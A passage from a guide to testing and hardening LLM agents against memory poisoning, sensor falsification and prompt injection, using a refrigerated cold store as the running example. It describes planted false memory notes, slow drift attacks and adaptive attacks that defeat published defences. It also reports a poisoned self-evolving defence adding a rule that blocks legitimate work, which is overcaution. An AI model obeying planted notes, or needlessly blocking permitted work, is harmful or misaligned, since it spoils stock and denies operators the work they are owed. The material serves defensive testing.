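When there was no attack, the layers raised the mean cost only slightly, from 39.9 to 41.0, and added about 0.13 milliseconds to each 5-second round.

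### The false memory that no layer noticed

In one version of the attack, all the reports were genuine, but the attacker planted a false record of a past decision in the agent's memory. The first three layers examine only current reports, so they detected nothing wrong. The neglect limit checks schedules, and the fallback is triggered only by rejections, of which there were none. The attacker's schedule went through in 1.6% of rounds, about ten times the rate for the other attacks against the full set of layers.

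The cost did not rise, but it is unclear why. The neglect limit may have repaired the damage, or the false record may only have shifted the model between equally good schedules. A record written to cause more harm might have raised the cost.

The system lacked a layer that checked stored records. It already kept a tamper-evident log with a hash of each report and the schedule that followed. Before the model read its memory, software could have compared each record with that log and dropped any that didn't match. The study did not try this, but it would be easy to add.

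### How far the drone results go

Homaei and colleagues tested only one response to a rejected report, reusing the last accepted one. They therefore limit their conclusion to that response and do not say that detection is harmful in general. The software could have calculated signal loss from positions, a better substitute for that part of the report, but they did not test this.

The low costs for the two most careful attackers need the same caution. The attacker who changed only the backlogs had to stay so close to the truth that the average change was about half a percent, so the result mostly confirms the team's calculation of how much falsification the checks allow. That calculation assumes a small area and a known maximum number of new packets per round. The attacker can falsify more if the area is larger or the maximum is uncertain. The attacker who knew the first four layers ran a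 copy of the model and tried eight possible reports each round. The average cost rose only to 43, but two of the 30 runs lost about 50 extra packets each, and the neglect limit did not take effect in either.

How much damage an attack does also depends on the agent. The same kind of attack multiplied the cost by about three here and by about 14 in an earlier system with a different scheduler. These results come from a simulation with one small model, and the team did not run all five layers against the simplest attacker. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that an agent can't keep planning from old data indefinitely, whatever its reason for rejecting new data.

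### What to install first

Few operators can install seven layers at once. The drone results support doing the first two items below first. The order of the others is a judgement based on cost and on which ones can't be done later.

1. Start with action limits and a fallback. They reduce the harm from all four threats without having to recognise any of them. For the cold store, these are the thermostat and the fixed range of target temperatures.

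2. Add gap handling before any check that can reject data. Feeds fail without attackers, and every later layer will sometimes discard a good reading. A maximum age and a default action stop those rejections from doing what they did to the drones.

3. Restrict what the agent can store, and start keeping dated copies of the memory, the log and the model. Fixed forms for memory notes are cheap. The copies are urgent because nobody can make last spring's copy in September. Voting and random sampling can wait.

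4. Add simple value checks, including at least one comparison with an independent source. For the cold store, that means the range limit, the rate limit and the thermostat's probe. Learned detectors can come later, if at all.

5. Sign the readings. This is the best protection against an intruder at the gateway, but managing the keys takes continuing work. If the agent's settings can be changed over the network, signing those commands should move up to first place, because an intruder who can rewrite the limits has no need to forge a temperature.

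6. Corroborate claims in text. Until this is in place, staff can approve any change that a supplier's notice asks for, which is manageable with a few notices a day.

7. Set up drift monitoring last, since it needs months of trustworthy records before its alarms mean much. The recording of true outcomes should begin on the first day, though. Meanwhile, engineers should switch off automatic updates to the baseline and the model, so that a patient attacker has nothing to teach.

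Other agents may need a different order. An agent that trades on news should move corroboration up to third place, because false text is the most likely attack on it and it can lose money within seconds. Its fallback also differs, and might be to stop opening new positions and leave existing ones under fixed loss limits.

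## Testing the defences and setting alarm rates

An operator who has installed some of these layers still has to find out whether they protect the stock and how often they will raise false alarms. To measure both, the operator needs a test in which they know exactly which values are false.

### Running the agent on recorded data

The test starts with recorded data that someone has checked against an independent source. For the cold store, this could be 120 days of readings that agree with the fallback thermostat's probe. Engineers set every threshold on the first 60 days and test on the other 60, with hot days and busy loading days in both halves. Tuning the thresholds on the test data would make the measured false alarm rate too low.

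Recorded data doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent switches the compressor off during a replay, the temperature stays at 4 °C because the compressor was running when the recording was made. Replays are therefore good for counting alarms, but measuring spoiled stock requires a test in an empty cold room or a simulator. For the worst case, a simple simulator is enough if it raises the room temperature by 0.1 °C a minute while the cooling is off.

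The testers run a copy of the agent on the clean data, then repeat the run with one threat added and everything else the same. *MemGauge*, the test framework in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), pairs clean and poisoned conditions this way. A language model can answer differently each time, so each pair needs several repeats.

| Threat | What the tester does | Result without defences | Result to look for |
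|---|---|---|---|
| Forged record | Adds a memory note that the room stays cold for an hour without cooling | The agent leaves the compressor off when power is next expensive | The software rejects the note, or the command to stay off expires in time |
| Altered reading | Makes one sensor read 3 °C too low | The average is 0.6 °C too low | The agent stops using that sensor |
| Slow shift | Lowers all five readings by a further 0.1 °C each round | The room passes 8 °C after 3 hours 20 minutes | The comparison with the probe raises an alarm within about an hour |
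| Silent feed | Stops all readings while the compressor is off | The room can reach 8 °C in 40 minutes | Cooling starts before the last reading is too old |

The tester should make each change where a real attacker could make it. If the sensors sign their readings, a shift added at the gateway tests only the signature check, because that check rejects every altered reading. To test the value checks as well, the tester repeats the attack and signs the altered readings with valid keys.

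The four threats can be combined in 11 ways. Testers with little time should start with the combinations in which one threat disables the defence against another, such as by blocking the probe's signal while the data slowly drifts, or planting a note that the probe reads too high. They should also test the defences both one at a time and all together, because ConfGuard's decision check, when run alone, made sensor attacks more successful.

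Every attack also has to work on an undefended agent, or its failure against a defended one isn't evidence that the defence works. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with rules. In one of their three simulated workplaces, the attack success rate was 0% both with and without Progent. The small model they used read the planted instructions but ignored them, because its task was only to answer a question. The average attack success rates, 25.8% without Progent and 4.2% with it, include that workplace. Excluding it would raise the averages to about 39% and 6%.

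### Five measures

| Measure | In the cold store | What goes unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacks in which the compressor does what the attacker wants | An attacker who gains control but happens to do no damage this time |
| Harm to the task | Minutes above 8 °C and wasted electricity | A defence that rejects every forgery while the food spoils |
| Time to detection | Minutes from the first false value to the alarm | An alarm that comes too late to save the stock |
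| False alarm rate | Share of clean readings that a check flags | A check that catches every attack by flagging almost everything |
| Cost on clean data | Worse temperature control, delays and computing costs when nobody attacks | A well-protected agent that no longer does its job |

As the drone study showed, the first measure can improve while the second gets worse.

Time to detection is useful only when compared with the time until harm. An alarm after 35 minutes is early enough for the slow shift in the table of threats, but it leaves only 5 minutes to act if the feed has gone silent with the compressor off. An average can also hide late alarms. If nine silent-feed tests each end in an alarm after 10 minutes and the tenth takes three hours, the average is 27 minutes, but the tenth test ruined the stock. Undetected attacks have no detection time, and leaving them out makes a detector look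 faster than it is. Reporting the share of attacks detected in time to act avoids both problems.

Researchers often leave out how a defence affects performance on clean data. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) did not measure how the eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* affect normal cases, so they warn that attack success rates alone can't show which is best. The effect can be large. One of the memory screens that Sunil and colleagues tried rejected every record. Under attack, the agent that Narisetty's team tested completed 27% of its tasks with Progent and 45% without it. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls with Progent. The task figures don't show how well the agent would perform when it isn't under attack.

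A defence can also start blocking more legitimate work after it has been tested. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that generates a new rule whenever it observes a harmful sequence of actions. An attacker can exploit this process to add a lasting rule that stops the agent from doing legitimate work. The rule may still block the original attacks, so repeating only those attacks would not reveal the problem. Testers therefore need to repeat the clean tasks as well as the attacks after every update to such a defence.

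### Fourteen false alarms a day

The cold store's five sensors each send 288 readings a day, or 1,440 in total. A check with a 1% false alarm rate therefore flags about 14 good readings a day.

Suppose an attacker has altered one reading in 10,000, and the check catches 99% of altered readings. Out of 10,000 readings, which is about a week's worth, the check will almost certainly flag the altered one, along with about 100 good ones. The share of alarms that are real is

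0.0001 × 0.99 / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0098,

or about 1%. It is easy to expect 99% here, by confusing the share of attacks that cause an alarm with the share of alarms that come from attacks. The second figure depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are in the first place. Staff who have checked a hundred alarms and found nothing will probably not look very hard at the next one.

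Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change this result. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave one false alarm a week, and about half of all alarms would be real.

One way to lower the false alarm rate is to widen the threshold. If a sensor's noise follows a bell curve and the check knows what temperature to expect, a threshold of 0.77 °C gives a 1% false alarm rate and a threshold of 1.17 °C gives 0.01%. The wider threshold also lets an attacker shift readings by another 0.4 °C before the check raises an alarm.

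The other way is to raise an alarm only when the same sensor fails the check twice in a row. If false alarms are independent, the probability of two in a row is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, while the check still flags both of the first two readings in 98% of lasting attacks. This rule delays the alarm by 5 minutes and misses single altered readings, which do little harm in one round. But false alarms are often not independent. An open door may warm the air around one sensor for 20 minutes and cause several in a row, so engineers should count the alarms on recorded data instead of multiplying probabilities.

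An operator can base the rate on how many false alarms staff have time to investigate. If they can investigate two a week, the rate can be at most 2 in 10,080 readings, or 0.02%. This limit applies to all the checks combined, so seven checks on the same readings can't each have a rate of 0.02% unless they mostly flag the same readings. Alarms that don't call staff can be far more frequent. A check that only makes the agent cool a little more can keep its 1% rate, because its 14 false alarms a day use some extra electricity but no staff time.

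The one-in-10,000 figure treats altered readings as randomly scattered. But an attacker who controls the gateway for an hour alters 60 readings in a row, and a single alarm among them may be enough to expose the attack. Measured by readings, the check has still missed 98% of the false data. It is better to measure detection by the number of attacks caught, and false alarms by the number of separate calls to staff.

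### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose testers run 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%, but they cannot say that it is zero.

After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The limit is nearly 10% after 30 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. The same rule applies to false alarms. To support a claimed false alarm rate of 0.02%, engineers need 15,000 clean readings with no false alarms. Collecting them takes more than ten days, and a rate measured over ten days in March may not hold in July.

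The rule requires independent trials. Three hundred readings from one slow shift count as one trial, and 300 copies of a false supplier notice with different dates count as little more. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem. Its attacker was an AI program that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds in response to the defended model's replies. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary software filter that checked each reply before it reached the user let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

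The rule would put the filter's failure rate at no more than 0.02%. But many of the attacks were variations on earlier ones, so 15,000 overstates the number of independent trials. The limit also doesn't cover attacks that this attacker didn't try. The experiment is still good evidence for putting checks outside the model, because the same kind of attacker defeated all the other defences.

Real attackers can also try more than once. Narisetty's team cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against injected instructions in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed in 99% of cases. The actual figure is lower, presumably because some cases are much harder than others. Testers therefore have to run repeated attempts, because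 they can't calculate the result of many from the result of one.

### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks shows how well it handles attacks written without knowledge of that defence. The Mahalanobis detector in ConfGuard's tests already showed how misleading such a result can be for sensor data. The largest tests of adaptive attackers involve injected instructions.

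Zhan's team tested eight published defences on two agents built on small open models, using 100 cases. Without a defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one agent and 9% on the other. One of the best defences, extra training on examples of resisted attacks, cut the 56% to 12%. The researchers then gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, and used a program to optimise the wording of each attack. The success rate rose above 50% for every defence on both agents. A trained detector that had flagged 61% of the original attacks now flagged 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

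These rates are higher than some of those for the undefended agents, but this isn't evidence that the defences weakened the agents, because the undefended agents faced only the ordinary attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise with 12 defences, some against injected instructions and some against users who try to get harmful answers. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96%. For two defences that make the user's request stand out from outside text, it rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of four detectors.

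Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. One defence runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Attackers succeeded 95% of the time when they knew this and 76% of the time when they didn't.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants broke every case in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69%. This suggests that a test should include some human attackers, who should know how the defence works. It doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program, because the contestants' results were pooled. The researchers also found that language models used as graders could be fooled, and they checked all successful attacks by hand. The cold store can avoid this problem by scoring attacks on the room's temperature.

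Today's models resist such attacks much better, but how well depends on the attacker. In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 cooperating AI agents look for injections that would make a model take an action unrelated to its task (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). The agents shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

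| Defending model | Weakest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

The weakest attacker ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the strongest on Gemini 4 Argon. Argon had no failures in 100 scenarios against the weakest attacker, so the 3/n rule would have put its true failure rate against that attacker at no more than about 3%. The strongest attacker broke 13 of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts. This is consistent with the rule, since its limit applies only to the attacker used in the test.

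The unrelated actions were mostly harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about tutoring. A model may be more likely to take an action it recognises as harmless, so the rates for openly malicious actions could be lower. Google DeepMind, where the team works, also switched off the Gemini models' external protections for these tests, so the figures describe the models alone, not finished products.

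A failed adaptive attack may only mean that the attack was badly designed. Narisetty's team designed an attack to get around Progent, but it succeeded 2.6% of the time, less than the 4.2% for the standard attack. A competent attacker would use whichever of the two worked better in each workplace, which gives a success rate of 4.8%. That is a fairer estimate and still low, but the team tried only one adaptive design, on one weak model. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove a defence robust, only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

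In an adaptive test of the cold store, the testers know every threshold and try to make the room as warm as possible without causing an alarm. They can start with shifts at different speeds, from 0.01 °C to 1 °C a round, then add pauses, daily patterns and blocked readings. The result is the highest true temperature that any attack reached before the alarm or the thermostat stopped it. If that is 6 °C, the stock is safe from everything the testers tried, even though some attacks went undetected.

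### Attacks that wait

A test that ends once the attack is delivered will miss poison that takes effect later. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The four types of attack were chains of poisoned records, rewritten policies, hidden triggers and slow drift. The colleague describes the results in an article republished by the technology site Stuff.

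Slow drift and hidden triggers in particular could pass checks that looked at one step at a time, because nothing seemed wrong until later interactions. Some attacks also made the agent's behaviour look more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next, before they took effect. A tester who saw the suspicious behaviour fade might have concluded that the danger was over. The article supports longer tests, but it does not show how much they would help, because it does not give the share of attacks that single-step checks missed.

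In one such test, *MemoryDojo* (2026) adds one poisoned passage to a tool's output in the first session, then lets the agent continue with its tasks and save memories as usual. It measures separately whether the poison entered the memory, whether the agent retrieved it, whether it reached later tasks and how well the agent still did its work. The separate measures matter because a week without harm could mean either that the defence kept the poison out or that the poison is in memory but no task has yet led the agent to retrieve it.

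Suppose the cold-store agent has a 2% chance each day of retrieving a certain false note. A one-week test has a 13% chance of including a retrieval, while a 90-day test has an 84% chance. A simulator can run through 90 days quickly. Testers can also put the note straight into the model's input to see what would happen if the agent retrieved it.

All of this requires logging what the agent reads from memory as well as what it does. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) describes a telltale sequence in which a poisoned agent looks up a fact in memory and then sends an email. The sequence is visible only in systems where each lookup appears as a tool call. If the software adds notes to the model's input automatically, as many systems do, a log of tool calls will include the email but no lookup before it.

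### What a reviewer should ask for

Someone who has to judge whether an agent is protected should ask for the following evidence:

- A description of each attacker in the test: what it could change, which keys and thresholds it knew, and how many attempts it had.
- The results of the same attacks on the agent without its defences.
- All five measures for each threat and for the most dangerous combinations, with the number of independent trials. Where no attack succeeded, the report should give the upper limit, not just "0%".
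- The worst runs as well as the averages, including attacks that nobody detected.
- The number of false alarms a week, on clean data from different seasons that engineers did not use to set the thresholds.
- Results with each layer switched off in turn, which reveal layers that add nothing or make matters worse.
- A memory test that covers many sessions, with a log of the notes the agent retrieved.
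- A record of someone disconnecting the real gateway and timing how long the thermostat took to start the compressor.
- A list of the attacks that succeeded and what the operator changed afterwards. An empty list is more likely to mean weak testers than a perfect defence.

The operator should repeat the relevant tests after any of these events:

- a new model version, or a change to the agent's instructions, reasoning setting or tools
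- a new feed, a new kind of memory note, or a new person or program with permission to write to either
- a retrained model, a reset baseline, a changed threshold or a return to an older copy
- an update to a defence, including one that the defence makes by itself
- a replaced sensor, new gateway software or new keys
- an incident, a near miss or a published attack on a defence that the agent uses

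The operator should also repeat the adaptive tests on a schedule, perhaps every six months, even if nothing in the cold store has changed. Gemini 4 Argon, the same model in every column of the table above, went from resisting every attack to failing in 13 scenarios because it faced a better attacker.
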